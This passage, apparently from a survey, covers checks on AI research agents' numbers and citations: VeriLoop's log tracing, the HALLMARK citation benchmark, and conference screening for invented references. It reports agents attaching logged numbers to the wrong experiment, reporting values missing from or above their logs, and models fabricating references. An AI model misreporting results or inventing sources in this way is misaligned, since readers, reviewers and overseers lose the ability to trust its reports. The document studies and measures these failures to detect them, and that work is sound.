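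Haiku found the wrong denominator in all three reviews, even though it had written the script itself. A model can evidently miss a mistake while working and notice it when its only task is to look for mistakes. Sonnet missed the error every time.

Yang and colleagues recommend letting the code rules block a report and passing the number flags to the model as hints. This seems sensible because the code rules raised no false alarms. But their published comparison covers only the strict version, in which any flag blocks the report, so it's unclear whether the hints would help the model or mislead it.

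### How much the comparison can support

Sixteen projects are too few for a precise comparison. Codex's perfect result is compatible with a true recall as low as 65% and a false-positive rate as high as 30%. Its lead over the rules in recall comes from only two projects, and if the two checkers were equally good, two disagreements would both favour the same checker half the time.

The rules' recall is probably inflated because the team had seen these projects, and the models' recall may be inflated too. Every model found all five planted faults, and Sonnet's results differed from the others' only on one naturally occurring fault.

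The finding that the rules add no recall also depends on the label of one project. The team first labeled the project with the unlogged confidence interval as faulty, then changed it to clean after an internal audit. Under the original label, Codex misses one of eight faulty projects and the rules catch it, so adding the rules raises recall from 88% to 100% but also wrongly flags one clean report. The new label seems right, since the interval was correct and the report disclosed its origin.

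To test the rules on new material, the team stopped changing them and had Claude Haiku attempt 21 other scenarios from SciIntegrity-Bench. Haiku completed 18 and, by the team's own assessment, avoided the trap in all of them. The test could not measure recall because there were no faulty reports to catch.

The number tracer checked 289 decimals and wrongly flagged two, or 0.69%. One was the midpoint between two logged values, and the other came from an input file that the tracer didn't search. But a single flag is enough to block a report, so the rate that matters to a user is the share of clean reports wrongly blocked, which was 2 of 18, or 11%. Six of the 18 had no decimals long enough to check, and the rate among the other 12 was 17%. The code rules raised no false alarms here either.

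The team then applied a later version of VeriLoop to seven showcase papers by AI-Researcher, another research agent. VeriLoop could not trace 32 of 184 decimals. The team judged seven of these harmless and confirmed that the other 25 were missing from the published logs or higher than anything in them. Twenty came from one paper on recommendation systems. That paper reported a recall of up to 0.1226 for the top 40 recommendations, but the highest value in its 12 logs was 0.0693. Another paper gave two final training losses, but all five of its log files were empty. Readers therefore can't verify the losses, though the empty logs don't prove that anyone invented them.

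The code rules flagged none of the 79 scripts behind these papers. Yang and colleagues report this as a false-positive rate of zero, but rules that never flag anything would also score zero, so the rate is weak evidence of how well these rules work.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

VeriLoop's tracer mostly checks whether a number appears in the logs, but a logged number can describe something other than what the paper reports. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by hand-labelling 256 numbers in papers by nine research agents. Of these, 211 were actual results, and the agents' files did not support 53 of those results. For 47 of the 53, the value was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported a standard deviation as a mean error, and another gave the baseline's score as its own method's.

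A simple search for matching values accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. VeriLoop's rules about named log files and paired values would catch some of them, but only if the report names a file or gives a pair. The same problem affects financial reports. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) found in *NumTrace* that most of the faulty claims made by three agents attached the right number to the wrong item.

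Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote stricter rules that also compare words. If *C* is the set of words around a number in the paper and *E* is the set of words around a matching value in the files, the score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

The rules certify a number only if its best match scores at least 0.12 and beats ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and the files contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the rules certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the rules did not certify the result.

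The rules certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were correct. But in a held-out sample, the rules certified only about a third of the correct numbers, and most of the numbers they left uncertified were correct. Blocking every paper with uncertified numbers would therefore stop many sound papers.

Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the three best matches for each number, recognized 95% of the correct ones. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with seven for the rules. But it accepted about twice as many numbers overall, so the difference in error rates was smaller. Around 11% of the numbers it accepted were wrong, compared with 8% for the rules. In the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were correct. Using the rules alongside the model therefore helped here, unlike in the VeriLoop test, though the model could not open the files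 itself.

An agent can make its numbers easier to trace by recording the source of each one as it writes. The system in *ScientistOne* cites a log line for each number, and 627 of the 639 numbers in its papers matched the cited lines. But the check allows a difference of 5%, so it would miss the swapped digits from the first example, 87.3 for a logged 83.7.

### A check before the writing starts

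*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that must pass a check before it can leave the experiment stage. Its code must have run successfully on the real data, and every number it reports must appear in the printed output. If it reports several significance tests, it must correct for all the tests it ran, including those it left out of the paper. If the check fails, the agent receives the reason and continues working. A later check compares the numbers in the draft with the experiment record and undoes any language edit that changes a number or a citation.

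In 36 runs, the checks on ideas and experiments blocked 115 attempts to finish a stage, only one of them because a reported number did not appear in the output. Li, Fei and colleagues take this as a sign that outright fabrication is rare when agents copy their numbers from real output. That may be true, but a number from the wrong experiment would also pass, so the count doesn't measure how often the agent misreported its results.

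The most common reason for refusal, with 51 cases, was that the agent had kept a statistically non-significant analysis among its findings. The check makes the agent remove such an analysis from the manuscript unless it is the main result of a study that reports a null finding. This rule prevents the agent from presenting a weak result as a discovery, but it also hides failed analyses from readers. The agent removed 67 of its 332 analyses this way, and they remain only in the execution record.

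## HALLMARK: how well citation checkers detect invented references

A research agent's logs can confirm a reported result such as the 87.3%, but not that the cited paper by Smith et al. exists. To check that, a citation checker has to compare the bibliography with outside records, usually public databases of papers. These checks are error-prone, even though a reference has only a handful of fields and so looks easier to audit than code. The databases have gaps, people also make mistakes in references, and invented references are often so rare that most of a checker's flags are false alarms.

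### From a reference to a verdict

Suppose the agent's bibliography contains this entry in BibTeX, the usual reference format for LaTeX papers:

```
@inproceedings{smith2023,
  title     = {Robust Features for Small Image Datasets},
  author    = {Smith, Anna and Lee, David and Novak, Petra},
  booktitle = {NeurIPS},
  year      = {2023},
  doi       = {10.1234/example.57}
}
```

The checker first parses the entry into fields. This is simple with BibTeX, but with a PDF the checker has to find the reference list, rejoin entries split across pages and work out which words are the title.

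It then looks up the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for each publication. If the registry has no such DOI, something in the entry is wrong. If the DOI works, the checker knows only that someone registered it for some publication. The agent may have copied it from another paper, or made up a string that happens to be in use. The checker therefore has to retrieve the record and compare it with the entry:

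| Field | Entry | Record behind the DOI |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Robust Features for Small Image Datasets | Soil Moisture and Wheat Yields |
| Authors | Smith, Lee, Novak | Garcia, Chen |
| Year | 2023 | 2019 |

A program that only tested the link would pass this reference.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) describe their own open-source checker, bibtex-updater, in *HALLMARK*. Because many real references have no DOI, the checker also searches CrossRef (a DOI registry), DBLP (a computer science bibliography) and Semantic Scholar for the title and first author. It scores each result, weighting the title 70% and the authors 30%, and compares the best one with the entry field by field. It has a list of aliases for 17 conferences and journals, so "NIPS" matches "NeurIPS".

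Judging whether a reference is real is easy if every field matches a database record or if a record clearly contradicts the entry. It is harder if no database has the paper, because the paper may be invented or the databases may be incomplete. In such cases, bibtex-updater can return "uncertain".

Some checkers reduce the comparison to a single score, which can hide a serious error. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, uses

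score = 60*T* + 20*A* + 20*Y*,

where *T*, *A* and *Y* measure from 0 to 1 how well the title, authors and year agree. A score of 80 confirms the reference. *T* is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words in both. Take "Attention Is All You Want", a misquotation of the well-known paper "Attention Is All You Need". The titles share four of six words, which gives 40 points, and the correct authors and year add another 40. The misquoted title therefore just passes. So does a reference with the right title and year but another paper's authors.

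### Fourteen kinds of faulty reference

HALLMARK is a test set of 2,526 BibTeX entries, of which 1,036 are sound and 1,490 are faulty. Most of the sound ones are papers from five machine-learning and AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty ones by changing fields in real entries. They also wrote some by hand, had a model generate others, and took 108 from documented cases. The table lists the 14 types of error and the share of each that bibtex-updater caught, with "uncertain" counted as a miss:

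| Error | Caught by bibtex-updater |
|---|---:|
| The DOI does not exist | 100% |
| The conference or journal does not exist | 44% |
| The authors are placeholders, such as John Doe | 100% |
| The year is in the future | 100% |
| Real authors, invented title | 100% |
| Real paper, wrong conference or journal | 45% |
| Real title, another paper's authors | 99% |
| Preprint cited as a published paper | 68% |
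| Working DOI, invented title and authors | 100% |
| Details merged from several papers | 100% |
| Real paper, most authors missing | 22% |
| Title wrong by one or two words | 88% |
| Entirely invented but plausible paper | 100% |
| Preprint with the wrong venue and year | 61% |

Each entry also has labels for six sub-tests: whether the DOI resolves, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is real and correct, the required fields are present, and the databases agree. "Attention Is All You Want" fails only the tests for the title and for agreement between databases. If a checker misses this entry, the labels show that the checker is weak at matching titles.

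HALLMARK has roughly similar numbers of each type, but real cases are much less even. Of the 72 real cases that Kim and colleagues classified, 40 were entirely invented papers. They found no documented cases of merged details, missing authors or preprints with the wrong venue and year. If faulty references had the same mix as those 72, bibtex-updater would catch about 96% of them, compared with 82% on the benchmark. The 96% figure may be too optimistic, since the 72 cases come from earlier audits, which were probably better at finding invented papers than subtle errors.

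### Models with and without search

Kim and colleagues ran a DOI lookup and twelve language models on 1,119 of the entries. The models had to judge each entry from memory. Some also got a second attempt with search tools:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
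| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater as a tool | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Cascade: bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

The DOI lookup misses most faults because, even among sound entries, only 46% have a DOI, and a DOI can be correct when the other fields are wrong. Some of its 21.8% comes from a few simple rules, such as flagging future years.

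DeepSeek's detection rate is nearly the same as Sonnet's, but mostly because it flags almost every reference. For most models, the hardest errors to detect were slightly wrong titles, of which GPT-5.1 caught 58%, and real titles with another paper's authors, of which it caught 45%.

These rates vary with the prompt and over time. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September with the same prompt and settings. The newest model in the main comparison came out in April, so current models may do better.

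### Why searching raised the false alarms

Search tools can raise a checker's false-positive rate, even though they should help it confirm that a paper exists. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater (both figures are from May). GPT-5.1, which already had a high rate, got slightly worse with database search.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the models interpreted the results. A model would often flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, treating the absence as proof that the paper was invented. To test the explanation, they took the language model out. They searched CrossRef, OpenAlex (another index of papers) and the preprint server arXiv for every title, and applied three fixed rules to the same results:

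| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag if any database lacks the paper | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if at least two of the three lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Incomplete database coverage explains the size of the gap. If each of the three databases independently held 65% of real papers, 73% of those papers would be missing from at least one database (1 − 0.65³), but only 4% would be missing from all three (0.35³).

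The experiment shows that reading search results this way can produce very high false-positive rates. It supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't measure how often the models read them this way.

The strictest rule also misses most faults, because a search still finds a real title listed with the wrong conference. bibtex-updater catches many of these by also flagging entries that conflict with a record.

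A failed search can cause the same mistake. During the tests, Semantic Scholar rejected the team's access key, and OpenAlex had started requiring a key earlier that year. If a checker treats such an error as "no record found", it counts a technical fault as evidence that a real paper is invented.

Search worked much better on 341 references written by ChatGPT, which Walters and Wilder had checked by hand for an earlier study. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater caught 97.5% of the faulty references. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the sound ones, compared with 47.0% on HALLMARK. The sound references in this set are journal articles, which the databases cover well.

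### Sending only the uncertain entries to a model

The cascade runs bibtex-updater first, which passes only the entries it cannot settle to a model. Of the 1,119 entries, bibtex-updater flagged 384, passed 498 as sound and sent 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five tool calls per entry. The cascade also flagged any entry that Sonnet left unresolved. The full cascade caught 600 of 606 faulty entries and wrongly flagged 19 of 513 sound ones.

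Sonnet contributed very little to this result. It flagged 151 of its 237 entries, left 84 unresolved and cleared only two. A rule that flagged every uncertain entry would have flagged just two more than the cascade. When GPT-5.1 replaced Sonnet, it cleared 11 entries, and the published rates imply that at least ten of those were faulty.

The model made more difference on biomedical references, where bibtex-updater could not classify 71% of the valid entries. With Sonnet as the second stage, the cascade classified all the valid entries but wrongly flagged 19% of them.

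The 3.7% is probably too optimistic for another reason. Kim and colleagues designed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and some of the sub-tests mirror its stages. They therefore treat the results of both bibtex-updater and the cascade as an upper bound and leave them out of their ranking. On a second part of HALLMARK, the cascade's false-positive rate was 5.8%.

Some evidence suggests that bibtex-updater didn't merely reproduce the benchmark's labels. An audit found that HALLMARK had wrongly labelled 52 real papers as hallucinated, and bibtex-updater had passed 40 of them. The choice of error types could still have favoured bibtex-updater.

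### What a flag is worth

Over half of HALLMARK's entries are faulty. In an ordinary bibliography, nearly all are sound, so false alarms make up a much larger share of the flags. Suppose a conference checks 10,000 references and 2% of them, or 200, are faulty:

| Checker | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 × 200 = 95 | 0.050 × 9,800 = 490 | 95 / 585 = 16% |
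| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 × 200 = 182 | 0.702 × 9,800 = 6,880 | 182 / 7,062 = 2.6% |
| Sonnet cascade | 0.990 × 200 = 198 | 0.037 × 9,800 = 363 | 198 / 561 = 35% |

With *r*, *f* and *p* again standing for the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the prevalence, a checker raises *rpN* correct flags and *f*(1 − *p*)*N* false ones among *N* references. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision formula from earlier. Dividing them by the false flags instead separates the checker from the material it checks:

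correct flags / false flags = (*r* / *f*) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Only *r*/*f* depends on the checker. This ratio is about 27 for the cascade, 9.5 for Gemini and 1.3 for DeepSeek. Flagging references at random would give 1, so DeepSeek's flags are only slightly better than random. Gemini's flags are more reliable than Sonnet's (*r*/*f* = 5.7), even though Gemini misses more than half of the faults.

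The true prevalence may be far below 2%. At the 0.14% given in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, the cascade's precision would fall to about 4%. Research agents can invent references much more often. One system in the *ScientistOne* comparison invented 21 of its 222 references, and at that rate the cascade's precision would be about 74%. A false alarm also does less harm in an agent's draft, because the agent can search again, whereas a conference might accuse a real author of fabrication.

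Naser's audit shows how a checker can look accurate when faults are common. Ten language models wrote 69,557 references on request, and 29,028 of them scored below the threshold of 80. To test the labels, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references the checker had labelled as invented. GPT-4.1-mini judged eight of them (11%) to be real.

If 11% of all 29,028 flagged references were real, the checker wrongly flagged about 3,100 real references, or 7% of all the real ones. If 2% of references were invented, its precision would be at most about 22%, even if it caught every invented one. The 7% may be too low, because the 29,028 also include "probable" matches with scores from 65 to 79, and 71 of 75 of those proved real. Naser calls the resulting hallucination rates conservative, but these errors make them too high. These error estimates rely on another language model's judgement,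 since no person checked the sample.

### Recent papers and untidy references

A model that judges references from memory can't recognise a paper published after its training data ends. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Real papers from 2021–2023 wrongly flagged | Real papers from 2024–2025 wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
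| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |

The two Claude models have some of the most recent training data of the models tested, so they may have seen more of these papers. That doesn't fully explain Opus's results, because in a separate test it accepted 84% of the real papers whose authors it could not name.

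Even the Claude models flagged about 95% of real biomedical papers from 2026 as invented, and nearly all the other models flagged every one. In 89% of these false alarms, the model's output included the date as a reason, for example that 2026 was in the future. The prompt did not state the current date, so adding it might prevent many of these errors.

Kim and colleagues also tried reminding the models that their knowledge has a cutoff and asking them to answer "uncertain" when in doubt. GPT-5.1 then stopped flagging real recent papers, but it declined to judge 94% of the recent entries and 53% of the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, declining to judge 49% of the recent entries and 9% of the older ones. A live database search has no training cutoff, though some databases take weeks or months to add new preprints.

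Checkers also have trouble with untidy references. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on two sets of references. The first has 3,586 official BibTeX records and 2,500 altered ones, and the second has 2,889 sound and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts and scholarly records. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the sound references in the first set but 1,379 (48%) in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% in the first and 26% in the second. Several other checkers gave consistent results across the two sets, but these two did not, although Shi and colleagues describe the results as consistent. A good score on clean BibTeX is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work on real manuscripts.

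Their own system searches the web and then, if necessary, scholarly sources such as Google Scholar, and a model compares the reference's fields with the search results. On the references from real sources, it caught 95% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. Of the references it flagged, 75% were faulty, but 14% of that set is faulty. If only 2% were, the same rates would give a precision of 27%. To save time, the system accepts a reference without searching if it is similar enough to one already verified, which might let through a title with one wrong word.

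### Does a real paper with wrong details count as invented?

Checkers use different definitions of a fake reference, and the definition affects every figure above. CiteAudit counts a reference as fake if no matching work exists or if any important field is inconsistent with the record, with some tolerance for preprints that were later published.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HALLUCITECHECKER*, compare only titles, arguing that references often abbreviate authors and venues or omit DOIs but usually give titles in full. Their tool measures similarity by the share of characters that would have to change, and flags a title that scores below 0.9 against every title in its databases. "Attention Is All You Want" differs from the real title, "Attention Is All You Need", in four of 25 characters, so it scores 0.84 and is flagged. The same four-character change in a 50-character title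 would score 0.92 and pass.

Applying each checker's rules to the same references gives different verdicts:

| Reference | HALLMARK's label | CiteAudit | HalluCiteChecker | Naser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real authors, invented title | Faulty | Fake | Flagged | Flagged |
| "Attention Is All You Want" | Faulty | Fake | Flagged | Accepted |
| Right title and year, another paper's authors | Faulty | Fake | Accepted | Accepted |
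| Right title, authors and year, wrong conference | Faulty | Fake | Accepted | Accepted |

HalluCiteChecker's narrower test runs offline on a laptop, so reviewers don't have to upload confidential manuscripts, and it takes about 7 to 35 seconds per paper. But its default databases are the ACL Anthology (a collection of papers on language processing), arXiv and DBLP, so it would probably flag many real papers from other fields. Sakai and colleagues report that it finds the hallucinated references from their earlier audit of a conference. That audit used much the same matching method, so the result is weak evidence of good recall. They give no false-positive rate.

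Wrong details are worth flagging because listing the wrong authors deprives the real ones of credit, and a garbled reference may be a sign that nobody checked the model's output. But people made such mistakes long before language models existed. Names also have several legitimate spellings, and author lists can change between a preprint and the published version. Calling all of these hallucinations puts a careless author in the same category as one who cites a paper that doesn't exist.

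How well the checkers did on the ChatGPT references depends on whether real works cited with the wrong authors count as invented. bibtex-updater caught all 139 invented works but only three of the 12 real works with wrong authors. Sonnet 4.6 caught 96% of the invented works and 18% of the real ones with wrong authors. Twelve cases are very few, but bibtex-updater caught 99% of the wrong author lists in HALLMARK, so the artificial errors there may be easier to detect than natural ones.

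The definition can also change which checker scores best. Kim and colleagues rescored HALLMARK to count a flag on any of four types of real but inaccurately cited work as a false accusation. bibtex-updater alone then beat the cascade, because the cascade's additional flags now counted as mistakes. Kim and colleagues want the research community to agree on a definition. Until it does, a checker could report "no such work found" separately from "work found, but the authors differ". A conference could then reject a paper for the first and ask for a correction for the second.

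## Conference screening for invented references

Some conferences now check whether the references in submissions exist, and a flagged reference can get a paper rejected. These checks show how well screening works outside a benchmark and how much of it people still have to do.

### The NeurIPS 2025 audit

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented references found by scanning 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers. They work for GPTZero, which sells the detection tool they used and so benefits from finding many. The usual count of affected papers is 53, but GPTZero's page also gives 51, the number its table lists.

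The tool flags every reference it can't find online, and a person then decides whether the errors look like a language model's or a human's. A real title with made-up authors counts as a model's error, while a dead link or a misspelt name doesn't. Some of the 100 were obvious, such as two entries by "Firstname Lastname and Others". Others were harder to spot, such as one that credits a well-known recommendation model to two researchers who published on a different topic at the named conference that year.

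*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that three to five reviewers had read each paper with invented references. Of these papers, 92% had only one or two invented references, which are easy to miss in a list of 40. The other four papers contain 28 of the 100 invented references, including 13 in one paper.

Human review therefore isn't enough to keep invented references out, even though NeurIPS had asked its reviewers to flag them. But the audit can't show how often reviewers miss them, because it covered only accepted papers and so left out any that were rejected after a reviewer spotted an invented reference.

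The 53 papers are not a full count either. GPTZero did not scan 449 of the accepted papers, and its rate of catching 99 of 100 flawed citations is self-reported. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely inventions in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers, or about 265 papers. That is five times GPTZero's count, even though the study counted only nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists. Some of these may be false alarms, but about four-fifths of the 265 papers would have to be wrongly flagged to bring the total down to 53.

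### Three people for every flagged paper

GPTZero had also scanned 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 while they were under review. It reported confirmed invented references in 50 of them, including some with average ratings of 8 out of 10. If those 300 were typical, about 3,300 submissions overall would have had at least one invented reference.

ICLR (2026), a retrospective by the conference's organisers, describes their screening. Software extracted the references from a submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, examined the flagged references first. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, then rechecked them all. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. If they confirmed that a cited work did not exist, or that its details were egregiously wrong, they rejected the paper without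 judging its merits (a desk rejection). Authors could appeal.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Valid submissions | 19,525 |
| Flagged by the reference checker | Not published |
| Confirmed by the chairs | Not published |
| Desk-rejected for any violation | 779 |
| Withdrawn by the authors | 5,042 |
| Accepted or rejected after review | 13,763 |
| Accepted | 5,355 |

(The desk rejections, withdrawals and decisions add up to 59 more than the submissions, perhaps because some papers count twice.)

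At most 779 submissions, or 4%, were removed for invented references. That is less than a quarter of the 3,300 expected from GPTZero's sample. The screening may have missed many affected papers, or authors may have withdrawn them first. The 300 papers in GPTZero's sample may also not have been chosen at random.

The organisers say the checker had a significant false-positive rate but don't give a number. Their one example is a bibliography entry that translated a paper's non-English title into English. No database lists the paper under the translated title, so the checker flagged the entry.

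Reading references from PDFs causes other false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* traced its own mistaken figure of 17% to this problem. Its first audit classified 939 citations as phantoms because missing spaces in the extracted text broke identifiers and fragments of tables looked like references to unknown works. A second audit used the papers' LaTeX source and matched 731 of the 939 to actual references, none of which was invented.

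Even a low false-positive rate creates a lot of work at this scale. With 40 references per paper, ICLR's submissions would contain about 780,000 references. The best system on HALLMARK wrongly flagged 3.7%, a rate that would produce about 29,000 false flags. If three people each spent two minutes on every false flag, they would need 2,900 hours in total. Russinovich and colleagues paid about $0.04 per paper for computing in one scan, and at that rate scanning all of ICLR's submissions would cost under $800. Kim and colleagues conclude that every flag needs human review, so the false-positive rate largely determines how much work screening creates for a conference.

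### From 741,656 references to 295 papers

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), the earlier audit behind HalluCiteChecker, reports the kind of figures that ICLR left out, but for other conferences. It covers every 2024 and 2025 paper at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and its sister conferences NAACL and EMNLP.

The researchers extracted the references from the PDFs and kept those that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference. They searched for the titles in four databases, using nearly the same matching rule as HalluCiteChecker. They treated each reference without a match as a candidate and checked it by hand.

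| Step | References | Papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extracted | 741,656 | 17,842 |
| Candidates after the title search | 4,104 | 2,950 |
| Confirmed by hand | Not counted | 295 |

They stopped checking a paper as soon as they had confirmed one invented reference, so the total number of inventions is unknown.

Their criterion gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They counted a reference as invented only if they found no corresponding work, or if they found a similar one but at least two of the reference's key details, such as the title and the authors, matched no reliable source.

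The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, had 154. Sakai and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound. For example, an invented reference to a journal article might never have become a candidate, and a real title with invented authors would not have become one either.

Nine out of ten papers with a candidate turned out to have no confirmed invention. The odds were much worse for papers with several candidates:

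| Candidates in the paper | Papers | Share with a confirmed invention |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% |

Conference chairs could save time by checking only papers with at least four candidates. In this audit, they would have checked 77 papers instead of 2,950, but would have found only 59 of the 295 affected ones. With a threshold of two, they would have checked 694 papers and found 172 affected ones.

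A manual check of this kind improves precision but can't recover what the title search missed. The second audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, for example, found 13 invented references, but its automatic first pass had put only five of them in the categories for likely inventions. The other eight resembled real works closely enough to count as partial matches. The true number may be higher than 13, since no one manually reviewed the 8,645 references that the program had marked as verified.

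*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, also raised many false alarms. Most of the references it flagged were valid variants or ordinary errors. It confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, most of them from a single 2026 conference, where 2.3% of papers had at least one.

### New rules at ACL, NeurIPS and arXiv

ACL 2026 rejected more than 100 papers after accepting them. According to its program chairs, an automated system flagged references in the final versions, and senior members of the program committee confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The chairs waited until this stage to run the check because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. Human reviewers had spotted many nonexistent references during the earlier review, which led to other desk rejections. The rule against invented references applies whether a person or a language model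 invented them. ACL's executive later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

NeurIPS (2026) now states in its handbook that hallucinated citations violate its code of conduct and that authors are responsible for every reference, whatever tools they use.

arXiv went further in May 2026, with a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. 404 Media quotes the announcement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. His examples include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes. Moderators must verify the evidence before any penalty, and authors can appeal, TechSpot reports.

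arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the details to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, but some may then have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times. All co-authors normally share responsibility if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and sanction the person who posted the paper.

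Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) gives some support to their doubt, as it estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent citations got past arXiv's moderators, whose job was never to audit reference lists. That estimate dates from the month of the announcement, so it doesn't measure the effect of the ban. arXiv also uses a detection algorithm and complaints from readers, but Sigurðsson says such algorithms soon go out of date as models and users adapt.

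### Who invented the reference?

An invented reference does not prove that a research agent wrote the paper, or even that its authors used a language model. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper, and more than one published paper cites it. An author could have copied the entry in good faith. A checker that accepts any Google Scholar entry as proof that a paper exists would pass the reference.

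Some invented references correspond to a real source. After GPTZero published its list, one team whose paper was on it supplied the reference they had meant to cite, a real preprint with the same first author but a different title.

Ansari found another of the 100 references in an early preprint and suggests that a language model had learned it from there. However, the preprint is probably an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper, since both use the name NFL-BA and the same technique. If so, the authors carried over their own mistake.

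Research agents may be less likely to invent references than people who ask a chatbot for them. Tay, a librarian who tested 100 references from AI research tools, writes that such tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with code. In the *ScientistOne* comparison, the second AI Scientist invented none, although another agent did. A conference that screens only for invented references would therefore let many agent-written papers through.

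### Whether one is enough to reject a paper

Jessica Hullman (2026), in the sarcastically titled *Machine learning research is not serious research*, argues for zero tolerance. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so she thinks a conference should treat even one invented reference like an invented experimental result, even if the rest of the paper is sound. Machine-learning researchers know that models make up references, so she concludes that those who don't check are not making it a priority to get the facts right. Dietterich concludes more broadly that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". ACL's chairs add that invented references harm others, since later authors and databases can pick up the nonexistent works.

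The NeurIPS board took a milder view of the 2025 papers in a statement that Hullman quotes. It said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, because an author may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted entry. Hullman knows of an even more innocent case, in which a friend asked a model to fix the formatting of a complete and correct list of references, and the model added a nonexistent paper with the friend as one of its authors. Hullman still thinks authors should leave time to check their references.

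Sakai and colleagues, whose study appeared at ACL 2026, oppose immediate penalties. They argue that reviewers accepted the affected papers for their contributions, that some errors come from databases, and that a correction is often enough when a paper has only a few errors. Penalties might also fall unevenly. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* finds that junior researchers produce a disproportionate share of invented citations, and a checker with unknown recall will catch some authors and miss others who made the same mistake.

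This dispute is partly empirical, because Dietterich's argument assumes that an invented reference is a sign of other faults. There is some evidence for this, since arXiv's moderators reject a disproportionate share of manuscripts with invented references even though they don't systematically check for them. But some of the affected ICLR submissions had very good ratings, though reviewers often miss faults in the code. Sakai and colleagues did not assess the quality of the affected papers, and GPTZero's audit checked only references and signs of AI-written text. It's therefore unclear how much we can infer about a paper's results from a single invented reference.

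Rejection is easier to defend as a deterrent, since authors can avoid it by looking up their references. ACL waited until papers had been accepted, but deterrence doesn't require that. Sakai and colleagues recommend giving authors a checker to use before they submit. A conference could also run an offline tool such as HalluCiteChecker on submissions while they are still anonymous.

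## Whether a cited source supports the sentence

A citation of a real paper by Smith et al. would pass conference screening even if the paper reported 85.3% and the citing sentence implied 82.3%. To find this mistake, a person or a model has to read the source and check whether it supports the sentence.

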